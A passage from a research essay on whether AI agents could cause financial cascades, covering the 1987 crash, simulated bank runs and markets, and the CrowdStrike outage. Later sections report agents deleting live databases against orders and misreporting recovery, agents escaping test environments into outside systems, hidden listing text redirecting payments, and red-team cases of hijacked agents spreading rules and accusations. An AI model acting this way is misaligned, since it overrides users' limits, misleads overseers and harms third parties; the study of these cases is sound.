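The S&P 500 lost more than 9% in the week ending Friday 16 October 1987. *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, a Federal Reserve paper (Carlson, 2007), describes how portfolio insurers still had selling to do at the end of that week. Some other institutions anticipated these sales and sold first. On Monday the index fell by about 20%. Portfolio insurers made roughly 40% of that day's futures sales, excluding sales by market makers.

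These insurers were separate firms that shared no foundation model but followed similar formulas, so spreading the same money over more of them would have done little to reduce the selling. In stories.finance's *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, a member of the presidential task force that investigated the crash recalls that the strategy covered $60–90 billion of shares, and that its inventors and imitators had sold the idea to too many investors.

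Regulators never agreed on how much of the fall portfolio insurance caused. According to Carlson, the Securities and Exchange Commission thought that portfolio insurers had made selling faster and more concentrated, and that other investors may have held back because they could not tell how much more selling was coming. An inquiry by the Chicago Mercantile Exchange concluded that portfolio insurance was one of many sources of selling and could not by itself explain the size of the crash. The acting chairman of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission said that trading records did not fit the pattern of a downward spiral. The episode is good evidence that a shared rule can produce a great deal of selling in one day, but weaker evidence that it can cause a crash by itself.

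### Agreement between different companies' models

Kohli's value of 0.48 for ρ comes from *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, by Jillian Ross and four co-authors. They gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios that varied in price trend, volatility, analysts' opinions and the gap between a share's price and its true value. For each model, they removed the part of its trading that the price gap explained, then compared what was left across the models. A ρ of 0.48 means that averaging any number of models would still leave about half of the variation in a single model's remaining behaviour.

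The remaining behaviour was more similar in pairs of models that scored higher on general ability tests. Coming from the same company made no significant difference. Ross and colleagues conclude that using more providers does not address the main cause of correlated behaviour, and that better models may make the problem worse.

Seven models are weak evidence for that conclusion. They came from only four companies, so about three of the 21 pairs could have shared a provider, which is too few to rule out a real effect. The remaining behaviour also isn't all error. Two good models may respond alike to a price trend because the response is sensible.

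Mixing models helped more in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026), which tested small models on quiz questions about common misconceptions. Errors had a correlation of 0.68 between agents on the same model and 0.40 between agents on different ones. Ten agents were therefore equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters if they shared a model and 2.2 if they did not. At a correlation of 0.40, even an unlimited number of different models would be equivalent to only 2.5 independent forecasters.

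Begin and colleagues trace much of the agreement to preference training, in which developers train a model towards the answers people prefer. In one family of models, this step raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. When they gave ten agents on one model different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, the correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44 with no measurable loss of accuracy. Different instructions therefore lowered the correlation nearly as much as different models did.

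Agreement among models is harmless, and can even help, when the models are right. Ross and colleagues simulated a market for one share whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later dropped to 90. As language-model agents replaced traders who bought and sold at random, the price stayed closer to the true value. The researchers then gave every agent comments that said the displayed value was 25–30% too high and told it to trade on a lower figure. With only AI agents in the market, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times the error with only random traders. One model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, traded in the wrong direction more often than not.

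Each of these markets used a single family of models, so the experiment didn't test whether a mixture would do better. A mixture might not have helped much, because all the agents read the same comments. Even without false information, the agents ran out of cash or shares at similar times because they started with identical portfolios. The researchers identify this as the main source of shared behaviour across model families in their simulated market, and it resembles Kohli's risk rules more than a shared flaw in a model.

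Mixing models can also fail to calm a market when there is no false information. In *Machine Spirits* (2026), Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues ran a market of six different models 50 times. Price bubbles formed in about half of the runs, although only two of the six models produced bubbles when trading only with copies of themselves. In *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), some pairs of models priced shares better than the worse of the two did alone, while others priced them about as badly.

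### Different failures

Kohli presents the results as qualifying Nagaraj and Lee's conclusion, but much of the disagreement comes from considering different failures. Nagaraj and Lee start with a fault that hits everyone who uses a given model. Kohli's main runs include ordinary market turbulence and rules that respond to it, but no such fault.

When Kohli does add a fault, concentration matters a great deal. In this test, agents using one provider's model become unjustifiably pessimistic for five days, as they might if someone had tampered with their data. The index falls by up to 1.05% if the provider serves 80% of agents, as in the consumer market, by 0.67% if it serves 40%, and by 0.19% if it is one of ten equal providers. Kohli puts the largest fall at about 5.7 times the smallest.

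Ten equal providers also give attackers ten targets. If each suffered such an incident at some point, the ten falls of 0.19% would total 1.9%, more than the single fall of 1.05% at the dominant provider. Diversification would still be worthwhile, because ten separate falls of 0.19% are much less likely than one fall of 1.05% to stop a market from working.

| Failure | Do more providers help? | Do slower sales, varied rules and a cap help? |
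|---|---|---|
| One provider's model is compromised | Yes, the fall shrinks from 1.05% to 0.19% | Not tested separately |
| Every provider's model misreads the news | No, the fall is 1.22% with consumer shares and 1.28% with ten equal providers | Yes, the fall shrinks from 1.22% to 0.64% |
| Risk rules sell during turbulence | No, the tail loss changes by +0.2% | Yes, the tail loss changes by −63% |

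A regulator worried about a bad update at a dominant provider should therefore want more providers, and one worried about a repeat of the 1987 crash should look at the selling rules. The remedy for one problem may not fix the other. The false comments in Ross's market belong in the second row of the table, since every model read them.

Kohli also says that model diversity helps against crowding, in which many clients buy or sell the same shares together. The simulation gives only weak support for this. With ten equal providers, large moves in individual shares relative to the index shrank by about 5% when agents held strong views and hardly changed when they held ordinary ones. Making advice more personal reduced these moves by 10–15%.

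### How far the result depends on the assumptions

The 5% market share is a scenario, probably well above the current figure. Kohli supports it partly with a survey in which 62% of 938 US investors used AI tools for investment decisions, but investors can ask a chatbot for ideas without letting an agent sell. The largest digital advice platform Kohli cites has $344.6 billion under advice, well under 1% of the US stock market's value. In the simulation, the tail loss is 0.62% at a 1% share, 1.41% at 5% and 2.16% at 15%.

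Losses rise this slowly because of the square-root rule. In *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* (2021), the physicist and fund manager Jean-Philippe Bouchaud reviews the evidence for it. The rule is well established for a single investor's large order, carried out in pieces over minutes or days, if the order is small compared with the market's total volume. Data outside those conditions are scarce. Kohli applies the rule to the combined sales of all agents, which can reach a full day's volume. *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility* (2025) tries to reconcile the rule for single orders with a linear relation between price changes and the total imbalance of orders.

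The difference could be large in a crisis. Bouchaud cites an estimate by the economists Xavier Gabaix and Ralph Koijen that selling $1 of shares across the whole stock market lowers the market's value by about $5. In Kohli's market, a day's volume is about 0.4% of the value of all shares, so by their estimate, selling that much would lower prices by 2%. The square-root rule gives the same fall if daily volatility is 2%. But if agents sold four days' volume before anyone absorbed it, prices would fall by 8% under the estimate and only 4% under the square-root rule.

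Kohli reran the simulation with a linear rule. Greater concentration among providers still did not raise market-wide losses, and the three measures together still cut the tail loss by 62%. But when every agent also had risk rules, the tail loss rose from 3.1% to 10.5% as the agents' share of the market rose from 5% to 20%. The finding about remedies therefore depends less on the choice of rule than the finding that losses grow slowly does.

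The 1987 crash gives another reason for caution. The $60–90 billion under portfolio insurance was roughly 2–3% of the value of US shares at the time. At that proportion, the main version of Kohli's model gives a tail loss of around 1%, but the market fell by about 20% in a day. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the crash was much rarer than a 1-in-100 event. Still, either portfolio insurance caused only a small part of the crash, as some regulators believed, or forced selling can do far more damage than the model allows.

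Buyers may also leave the market, as they did in the Flash Crash. When Kohli let sales have up to twice their usual impact in turbulent markets, the tail loss rose but the market did not collapse. When sales could have up to three times their usual impact, prices in one of three simulated markets fell without end. The markets with slower sales, varied rules and a cap all stayed stable. Three runs are too few to estimate how likely a collapse is, but they show that the model's mild results depend on buyers staying.

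The finding about providers depends most on how agents form their views. The agents adjust a fixed mix of shares and cash, and their disagreements are mostly about which shares to hold. A shared model would be more dangerous if an agent could decide to sell everything because of its opinion of the economy, as the test with pessimistic agents suggests.

Kohli's agents also run on equations rather than language models, with correlations taken from experiments on real models. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) instead uses the measured decisions of language models in a simulated market to find how many agents it takes for correlated behaviour to cause a crash.

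Real agents may choose risk rules as well as follow them. If thousands of clients ask the same model when to cut their losses, many could get the same answer, such as at a 15% loss. The shared model would then be the source of the shared rule. Kohli's simulation cannot show this effect because its rules don't depend on which provider an agent uses. More providers might help if their models recommended different thresholds. A platform could also vary the thresholds itself, whichever model it used.

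## What simulated markets of AI agents show

Kohli's simulation used equations, but other researchers have put large language models (LLMs) in charge of deposits, loans and shops in small simulated economies and counted how often those economies broke down. Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) ran the most direct test of the bank-run argument in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*. They built a simulator called FRAIL, in which each agent's decision changes the finances the others face in the next round.

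### Fifteen AI depositors and one bank

In FRAIL's bank run, 15 agents hold 15 units of deposits at one bank, which starts with 1.125 units of cash and 15.075 units of long-term assets. Each unit of assets pays 1.131 if held to the end, but 0.85 if sold early. In each of up to 12 rounds, every depositor can stay or withdraw everything. Withdrawing pays 1 per unit, while staying to the end pays 1.114 if the bank survives. The agents cannot communicate, and they see the bank's accounts one round late.

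The bank fails if it cannot pay a withdrawal, or if its cash plus the final value of its assets falls below what it owes the remaining depositors. At the start it has 18.175 and owes 16.71, which leaves a surplus. Once its cash runs out, it must sell assets to pay withdrawals. Each unit it pays out then reduces what it owes by 1.114, but uses up assets that would have brought in 1.33, a loss of about 0.22. The surplus is gone after depositors have withdrawn 8.48 units, more than half of all deposits.

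If the bank fails just past that point, depositors who stayed get about 0.84 per unit. A depositor who stays therefore risks losing 0.16 to gain 0.114, which makes sense only if she thinks the bank has at least a 59% chance of surviving. As in Diamond and Dybvig's model, both staying and running can be sensible.

In September 2026, Fu and colleagues ran the simulation five times with each of seven models. The bank failed in 27 of the 35 runs, or 77%, although no agent had instructions to cause trouble. It failed in every run with four of the models and in none with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

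The second setting has one borrower and eight lenders, whose loans come due two at a time over seven rounds. A lender whose loan is due can demand repayment or extend the loan. The borrower has almost no cash until its first assets mature in round 4, and gets only 0.70 per unit if it sells them earlier. It defaulted in 83% of runs, nearly always before round 4.

In the third setting, a crowdfunding project needs 14 units from 15 backers, who get their money back if it does not launch. Only 23% of these projects failed. Hesitation does less damage here because a backer who waits does not make the project less viable, whereas each withdrawal in a bank run weakens the bank.

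A model's results in one setting did not reliably predict its results in another. With DeepSeek agents as depositors, the bank survived all five runs, but with DeepSeek agents as lenders, the borrower failed in all five. With Claude Sonnet 5, the bank failed in every run and the borrower survived in three of five. A firm therefore could not conclude from a single test that a model behaves steadily under stress. With only five runs, even a model whose bank failed every time could have a true survival rate as high as 43%.

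### Promises to stay

Fu and colleagues then let agents make promises that the simulator enforced. In one version, the bank, borrower or project founder offers to pay agents who commit their money. In another, it asks for the same commitment without paying, and agents can leave after giving notice. In the third, depositors, lenders or backers form their own coalition and lock in their money. The table shows how often each setting ended in failure.

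| | No promises | Paid promises | Unpaid request | Coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank run | 77% | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Debt rollover | 83% | 49% | 37% | 43% |
| Crowdfunding | 23% | 3% | 14% | 14% |

Coalitions did best in bank runs and unpaid requests did best for debt, but the two differed by one simulation in 35 for bank runs and two in 35 for debt. Reruns with easier and harder financial conditions are better evidence for the ranking, because coalitions still led on total welfare in bank runs and unpaid requests still led for debt. Paid promises helped less in both because the promised payments count as debts, which push the bank or borrower closer to insolvency.

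The researchers think early commitments work by building confidence, but some of the effect is arithmetic. The bank becomes insolvent only after depositors withdraw 8.48 units, so if they lock in the other 6.52, a run cannot make it insolvent while the locks hold. Coalition members locked in 6.35 units on average in the first round alone.

Confidence probably played a part too. Depositors outside the coalition reported about a 20% chance of withdrawing in each round, whereas without any promises the figure rose towards 53%. But the promises also gave agents more recent information than the bank's accounts, which arrive a round late. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment cannot separate the effect of that information from the effect of the promise itself. With the two GPT-5.6 models, coalitions saved the bank in only one run out of ten.

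### How much the design decides

Fu and colleagues chose settings in which the bank survives if agents coordinate but may fail if they don't. The 77% is therefore not an estimate of how often a real bank would fail, and it may mostly reflect how close to failure the simulated bank started.

They tested this with four of the models by giving the bank more cash and better assets. By the same arithmetic as before, the stronger bank could lose about 11.5 of its 15 units before becoming insolvent. It still failed in 17 of 20 runs, compared with 19 of 20 for the original bank, so a thin margin is not the main reason the bank failed with these four models. The test did not include DeepSeek or MiniMax, the two models whose banks had survived most often.

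A less obvious problem is that the software decides each withdrawal at random, using a probability the agent reports. Because it draws again every round, small probabilities add up. An agent that reports 10% every time has a 72% chance of withdrawing at some point in 12 rounds. If all 15 agents did this and never reacted to one another, the original bank would fail about nine times in ten. At 5%, it would fail about one time in five. The agents cannot allow for this because their instructions omit the number of rounds.

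Random draws cannot explain all the failures. If each agent had a steady 10% chance of withdrawing, the stronger bank would fail only about a third of the time, so the agents' chances of withdrawing must have been higher. But Fu and colleagues have not run a version in which agents simply choose whether to withdraw, so the number of failures the draws caused is unknown.

FRAIL also leaves out most of the frictions that sceptics rely on. Its bank has no deposit insurance and cannot borrow from a central bank, and no human has to approve withdrawals. The simulation does impose one friction, a limit of 3.75 units of withdrawals per round, but most banks still failed.

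### AI agents in place of human depositors

Rajan and Ruaño (2026) used language models in *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* to stand in for the people who withdrew their money in March 2023. They simulated Silicon Valley Bank, First Republic (which failed that May) and a safer regional bank, each with 50 depositors. GPT-4.1 mini decided what each depositor did and could write a social media post for that depositor's contacts to read in the next round.

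In the main run, the withdrawal rate was 81.3% for uninsured depositors and 34.5% for insured ones. Silicon Valley Bank failed first, First Republic followed and the regional bank survived, as in reality. The 81.3% probably counts attempts to withdraw, many of which the simulation blocked because it let at most 10% of a bank's deposits leave per round. It cannot be the share of uninsured money that left, because no bank in that run lost more than 40% of its deposits.

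Much of the gap between the two groups may come from the instructions. In the published prompt, the researchers tell an uninsured depositor that she will probably lose most or all of her money if the bank fails. They also tell her that she is more likely to withdraw if her contacts are worried or many people withdrew in the last round. The researchers also scripted part of the banks' decline, and when they replaced the language model with a simple formula, the banks failed in the same order. The simulation therefore explores what happens if depositors respond to fear and rumour in a given way, but it is weak evidence about how AI agents would respond on their own.

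Its findings on how a run spreads between banks are more useful. Rajan and Ruaño switched the links between banks on and off and simulated each combination 20 times.

| Active links | How often First Republic failed |
|---|---|
| Social networks only | 5% |
| Spread of bad news about Silicon Valley Bank only | 5% |
| Customers with accounts at both banks only | 20% |
| Shared customers and social networks | 65% |
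| All three | 85% |

A regulator who tested these links one at a time would have badly underestimated the danger. AI agents could strengthen one of the links, because an agent that splits someone's savings between banks to keep the money fully insured also gives those banks a shared customer.

### Shops, restaurants and auctions

Agents that buy and sell goods could cause trouble even if no bank is involved. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, October 2025) describes an early test by Microsoft researchers. In the largest version, agents for 100 customers ordered Mexican food or building work from agents for 300 businesses. The best models came close to the greatest possible benefit for customers when they had a perfect search tool, but did worse with a realistic one. Customers' benefit also fell when the search returned 100 results instead of three, by 4% with GPT-4o, 44%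 with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

The agents also accepted the first offer 60–100% of the time, so a business gained far more from answering quickly than from offering a better price. Those models are now old, and newer ones may compare more offers before choosing. But models from several developers showed this bias toward first offers, so a mixture of those models would have shown it too.

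The researchers also hid instructions in a restaurant's description. These often led agents running on GPT-4o and two small open models to send every payment to that restaurant, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost entirely resisted them. Such text could act as a common shock because it reaches every agent that reads the listing. The simulated market could not collapse, however, because no business could go bankrupt and no agent learned from earlier purchases.

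*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulates a market in which five AI-run firms sell the same product for up to 365 days and can go bankrupt. Each unit costs them 1, overheads are 2 a day, and about 30 customers arrive daily. Every customer compares a few firms and buys from the cheapest. When customers compared three firms, 87% of firms run by Gemini 3 Flash went bankrupt, as did 67% of those run by GPT-5.4. The firms kept undercutting each other until they were selling below cost. Prices then rose to more than three times cost, because the few survivors had little competition. None of the firms run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 went bankrupt, and they charged about twice their costs.

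Karten and colleagues then instructed some firms never to sell below cost, whatever their rivals did. This worked when each customer saw only one firm. When customers compared all five, more than 65% of firms went bankrupt, even when every firm had the instruction. The market's rules help explain this. When everyone sees every price, the cheapest firm makes all the sales until it runs out of stock, so a firm that holds its price may sell nothing.

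Such a firm does not last long, because the simulation also taxes 5% of its cash every day. Firms start with 500 in cash and pay overheads of 2 a day, so a firm with no sales would survive 250 days without the tax but only about 51 with it. The bankruptcy rates therefore depend heavily on a rule that few real shops face. Each rate also comes from just 15 firms, five in each of three runs. With GPT-5.4 and customers who compared three firms, bankruptcies were more common when three firms had the instruction than when none did, but the difference may be due to chance.

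Retraining models was more promising than giving them instructions. Karten and colleagues trained a small model to keep prices stable in simulated markets, and the survival rate of its untrained competitors rose from 0% to 68%. They trained it against a fixed opponent, so they don't know how it would perform against rivals that adapt.

A second market in *Agent Bazaar* shows how trade can shrink without bankruptcies. Twelve sellers offered used cars to 12 AI buyers, and one fraudster controlled some of the sellers. Even when the fraudster controlled nine of them, buyers avoided most of the bad cars, and the fraudster took 10–17% of revenue. But the buyers' caution also left honest sellers with fewer customers, as bids fell from ten per round when the fraudster controlled three sellers to about six when the fraudster controlled nine.

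*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar lack of trade in an auction. It repeats with LLMs an experiment that the economist Vernon Smith ran with people in 1962. The 11 buyers each have a private maximum price, and the 11 sellers each have a private minimum. Supply and demand balance at $2, with about six trades, but none of the traders know this. Smith's traders still found that price over five rounds. The table shows how widely prices were scattered around $2, as a percentage of that price, and how much of the possible gain from trade the AI markets achieved.

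| Traders | Scatter, round 1 | Scatter, round 5 | Gain achieved, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in 1962 | 11.8% | 3.5% | – |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 27.6% | 11.7% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 15.6% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 28.1% | 72% |

The AI traders mostly improved their offers by one cent at a time. A $2 gap between the best offers to buy and sell takes 200 such steps to close, and each round allowed only 300 turns. GPT-5.4's traders usually waited until the gap had almost closed before trading, and averaged only two to four trades per round. The smallest model did best, although the experiment was not designed to test the effect of model size. Longer rounds might have produced more trades. Still, if traders all hold out for another cent, a market could be slow to recover after a shock, when it is most important that someone accept a price.

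So the agents failed in opposite directions, with the bank depositors and the shops doing too much and the auction traders too little.

### A result that came from the test

Simulations like these can also produce a result that has little to do with the agents, as Zhu and Chang (2026) found in their own work, *When Guardrails Look Effective*. They had AI buyers and sellers negotiate over hotel rooms, and tested two rules. One stopped sellers from asking about a buyer's budget, and the other from forcing extras such as breakfast into the basic price. At first the rules seemed to raise the combined gain of buyers and sellers for all three model sizes.

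Zhu and Chang then noticed that sellers under the rules had also used a different form for their offers, one that let buyers pick the extras they wanted. They reran the test with the same form for everyone.

| Size of model (billions of parameters) | Effect of the rules at first | Effect with the same offer form |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | +87.4 | +7.2 |
| 3 | +35.0 | −13.9 |
| 14 | +28.8 | +23.8 |

Most of the benefit with the smallest model had come from the form. Zhu and Chang weakened the evidence further when they repeated some of the runs. They took the four buyers whom the rules had helped most with the largest model, by an average of 229, and ran each case three more times. The average benefit fell to 37.6, with a margin of error that included zero.

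They also found that a seller with stronger instructions to pursue profit earned less than one with ordinary instructions (33.8 against 57.5). That test covered only three buyers, but it casts doubt on whether an agent labelled "self-interested" behaves like a self-interested firm. Zhu and Chang recommend four checks before drawing conclusions about policy: whether agents respond to their incentives, whether only the policy differs between the groups, whether the effect persists when the experiment is repeated, and whether the accounts include both sides' gains and losses.

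FRAIL passes some of these checks. Its accounts cover the bank as well as the depositors, and the high failure rate without promises does not depend on a comparison between two set-ups. The benefit of promises is less certain because it comes from comparing set-ups that also differ in the timing of news. The first check is harder to apply, because a much stronger bank survived only slightly more often than the original. The agents may have paid little attention to the bank's finances, but agents that expected a run would have had good reason to withdraw from either bank.

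Zhu and Chang used small, older models that negotiated with copies of themselves, so their numbers are weak evidence about today's best agents, but their criticism of the method does not depend on which model is used.

### Comparisons with people and with mixed models

FRAIL has no human players, so it cannot show whether AI depositors run more readily than people would. Rajan and Ruaño come closer to an answer by comparing GPT-4.1 mini's first choices with those of people in a laboratory bank-run experiment. As the riskier of two banks became more fragile, the model moved towards the safer one, as people did, but its choices varied less than theirs. This variation matters because a few depositors who refuse to withdraw can stop a run. Struski and colleagues warn against assuming that AI agents behave like people in such simulations, since their own AI traders did not.

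*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviews 15 studies that compare language models with people in strategic games. Models did worse in games that require coordination, such as one in which two players want to attend an event together but prefer different events. A bank run is also a coordination problem, but with many more players.

The review also covers an experiment by Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in which people guess a number and the winner is whoever comes closest to a set fraction of the average. A low guess makes sense for a player who expects the others to reason carefully. People guessed significantly lower against language models than against other people. Similarly, a human depositor might leave a troubled bank sooner if she thought agents controlled most of the other deposits.

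Earlier research found only a weak link between what human investors expect and what they buy or sell. *Dissecting AI Trading* tested 14 models in a simulated share market and found that the agents' trades followed their stated forecasts much more closely. If that holds for bank deposits, agents would lack some of the inertia that keeps people's money in place.

In some comparisons, AI does no worse than people. Saxena and colleagues adapted for language models a laboratory experiment in which six people forecast a share's price for 50 periods, and higher forecasts pushed the price up. The share was worth 60, but the human groups produced large bubbles. Earlier studies had found that language models formed fewer bubbles than people. Of the 15 models Saxena and colleagues tested, some kept the price near 60, while others produced bubbles much like the human ones.

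Their mixed markets are relevant to FRAIL's other large gap, that every agent in a run uses the same model. Suppose DeepSeek agents held seven of the 15 deposits in FRAIL's bank. If they did not withdraw, as in FRAIL, the bank would remain solvent even if the other eight depositors all withdrew, because it can lose up to 8.48 units. By this reasoning, a mixture of models would be safer than most single models.

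But FRAIL tested the DeepSeek agents only with one another, and they never saw most of the other depositors leave. In the mixed share markets, advanced models that had kept to the share's true value when trading on their own began to follow the trend when other traders did. Gemini 3 Flash made more money that way and made prices more volatile. If DeepSeek's depositors adapted in the same way, they would join the run, and a mix of models would protect the bank much less than DeepSeek's results in FRAIL suggest.

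## What real incidents show about spread

No one has documented an economy-wide cascade caused by AI agents. The incidents on record are smaller, and most stayed within one firm or spread to only one other. The best-measured example of a single shock hitting many firms at once is a faulty software update in July 2024, which did not involve AI agents.

### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike sells security software that many large organisations run on their Windows computers. On 19 July 2024 it sent out an update containing 21 data fields, but the software expected 20. According to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024) of its investigation, the mismatch made the software read memory outside its permitted range, which crashed the computers. Four earlier updates of the same kind, in March and April, had caused no trouble.

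The faulty update was live for 78 minutes, as Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports. Withdrawing it protected computers that had not yet received it, but staff often had to repair the crashed ones by hand. More than 97% of the computers running the software were back online by 24 July, according to ITPro's *Millions of devices bricked and $5.4 billion in losses*, and CrowdStrike reported about 99% by 29 July. The number online normally varies by around 1% from week to week, so recovery was nearly complete after ten days.

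Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update crashed 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. But it disrupted 124 of the 499 large US companies in *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024), an analysis by the insurance company Parametrix that excludes Microsoft. The table gives Parametrix's loss estimates. The shares for health care and banking come from Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024).

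| Sector | Share of firms disrupted | Estimated direct loss |
|---|---|---|
| Airlines | 100% | $0.86 billion |
| Health care | about 75% | $1.94 billion |
| Banking | about 75% | $1.15 billion |
| All 499 firms | 25% | $5.4 billion |

The share of machines was a poor guide to the damage because CrowdStrike's customers run so many critical services.

The total loss was about 0.03% of the 499 firms' annual revenue, or less than three hours' worth. That figure leaves out some of the harm. Hospitals cancelled surgeries and emergency call centres were out for several hours, according to Communications of the ACM. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* identifies disruptions to nearly 1,100 online services at 759 US hospitals. Air travel came closest to a systemic failure, because the outage disrupted every airline on Parametrix's list at the same time.

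The companies whose computers crashed bore most of the cost. Parametrix expected insurance to cover only 10–20% of it. Fortune (2024) reported two other estimates of insured losses, which together spanned $300 million to $1.5 billion. Delta Air Lines later sued CrowdStrike.

This was mainly a common shock, with only a small cascade. Each computer crashed because it had received the bad update directly, not because another computer had crashed. Failures could still spread through services that other firms relied on, and Parametrix looked for signs of this among more than 6,000 software and IT companies. About 700 of them reported an interruption that day, compared with around 300 on a normal working day, and the share of interruptions that were critical rose from 18% to 39%. Some earlier outages had interrupted more than 1,000 companies.

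Parametrix attributes the limited effect to these companies mostly running Linux, a different operating system, on their cloud machines. The sector that many others depend on was therefore largely unaffected by the fault. This is real-world evidence for the result in Kohli's simulation that variety among suppliers helps when one supplier's product fails. It doesn't show how much the failure spread, because the $5.4 billion excludes knock-on losses.

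CrowdStrike's product was itself a safeguard against cyberattacks. If thousands of firms used the same software to supervise their agents, a fault in it could also disrupt many of them at once.

### When agents exceeded their limits

Some losses from AI agents began with permission to change live data. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) retells a case from a report by Google Cloud and the security firm Mandiant. A global financial-services provider let an agent reconcile anomalies in its accounts and gave it direct access to its billing databases. When the agent's formatting tool failed on a corrupted record, the agent kept trying to fix the problem. In under an hour it made more than 15,000 paid requests to other software, costing about $50,000, and disrupted live transactions.

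No attacker was involved. Churchill blames the lack of a limit that would have halted the agent, so it is debatable whether the agent exceeded its authority or merely used authority that was far too broad. The firm presumably paid the bill, but the disruption would also have affected the other parties to the transactions.

In the best-known case from 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was testing Replit's coding agent that July, said that it deleted a live database of business contacts although he had told it not to change anything. The agent then wrongly told him that he could not restore the data. He recovered the database, and Replit's chief executive apologised and promised him a refund.

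In April 2026, another coding agent, Cursor, deleted a company's database in nine seconds, according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026). A person watching would have had almost no time to stop it. The immediate loss fell on the company whose data was deleted. The article describes Cursor as operated by Anthropic, but a separate company, Anysphere, developed it. Even a news report about one agent at one firm can name the wrong company, and a delegation chain would involve many more companies.

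These losses reached the agents' users and perhaps their customers, but there is no sign that they caused failures at other firms. Each agent had access to one organisation's systems, and no other firm's agents were monitoring those systems and reacting to them. A trading or treasury agent would be different because its actions move prices and deposits that others monitor.

It is hard to say how common such incidents are. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. But Cyera sells data security software, and its count can't give a failure rate without the number of agents that caused no trouble. *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue* (Cawley, 2026) reports a survey in which most firms said a rogue agent had affected their business or customers. Those firms can hardly be typical, since most UK businesses in the government's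 survey earlier that year did not use AI.

### Agents that entered other organisations' systems

In 2026 it emerged that agents being tested at several AI companies had reached real systems outside the tests. *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem* (Schuett, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents accidentally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. By early October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to *AI Agents Broke Boundaries, Costing OpenAI $500K Daily* (Cross, 2026). Cross adds that models from Anthropic and Google also left their test environments in separate incidents and reached systems at three outside companies.

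The developers had delegated only the test, so the agents went beyond their authority. Trouble also crossed from one organisation to another, which it had not clearly done in the database cases. (Barr reported that banks, too, have found agents they could not identify trying to act in customers' accounts.) But in each known case the trouble went directly from the developer to the affected organisation, and there is no record of it spreading further. An organisation that was warned did not necessarily suffer a loss.

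According to Cross, OpenAI was spending $500,000 a day to examine 50 petabytes of data about what its agents had done. A month at that rate would cost about $15 million. OpenAI was unusually well placed to trace the agents' actions because it had built the models and run the tests itself. In the treasury example, where four companies share the record, the same work would probably be harder, and no single company would have an obvious duty to pay for it.

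### Failures passed between agents

Researchers have seen failures pass from one agent to another in a laboratory. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six agents, four on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual computer, memory and email account, shared a chat server with people and other agents, and could change its own instructions. Twenty researchers used the agents for two weeks and tried to make them fail.

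In the clearest case of spread, an outsider persuaded an agent to follow rules the outsider controlled. The agent then removed people from the chat server, sent unauthorised emails and tried to make other agents shut down. It also shared the rules with a second agent, although nobody had told it to. In another case, someone posing as an agent's owner asked it to spread a false accusation against a third person. Within minutes, several people had received the accusation by email.

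Nagaraj and Lee assumed that a compromise can travel through persuasion as well as through technical links, and these cases support that assumption. The cases don't provide a value for R, which would take many trials to estimate. Shapira and colleagues were looking for vulnerabilities, not measuring how often they occur, so their results fit an R of 0.1 as well as an R of 2.

Warnings can spread in the same way. A researcher asked both Claude agents to move a file she had no authority over. One refused and the other complied. Later, the agent that had refused warned the other that the request looked like manipulation, and they agreed to be more careful. Both ran on the same model, so agents that share a model don't always fail together, although one pair can't show how often they differ.

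In another test, the agents' agreement was less reassuring. A researcher emailed the same two agents, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents correctly rejected the story, but they checked it by messaging the supposedly stolen account. If the theft had been real, both would have trusted the thief, and each would have taken the other's agreement as confirmation.

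Two other agents, told to keep replying to each other, did so for at least nine days. They used only about 60,000 tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), which cost little at normal prices. The accounting agent's loop cost $50,000 in less than an hour because each step was expensive and affected live systems.

The study also bears on the accountability gap. At the request of someone other than its owner, one agent disabled its own email program to protect a secret. This failed because the message was still in the online mailbox, and the owner had to reinstall the program. Shapira and colleagues had detailed records of the exchange, but they leave open whether the fault lay with the person who asked, the agent, the owner who had set no access controls, the developers of the agent software or the company that trained the model. Better records would therefore not have been enough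 to settle who was responsible, even for such minor damage.

The laboratory was harsher than most workplaces because the agents had few restrictions and faced people who were trying to break them. It was milder in that humans started most of the agents' actions, the agents rarely pursued goals on their own even when told to, and none of them controlled any significant amount of money.

### What the Bank of England concludes

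The Bank of England's November 2026 *Financial Stability Report* cites recent incidents as evidence that agents are hard to control, both individually and in groups. The report and the Bank's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) both conclude that such developments make cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to financial stability and tie financial firms more closely together through common technologies and suppliers.

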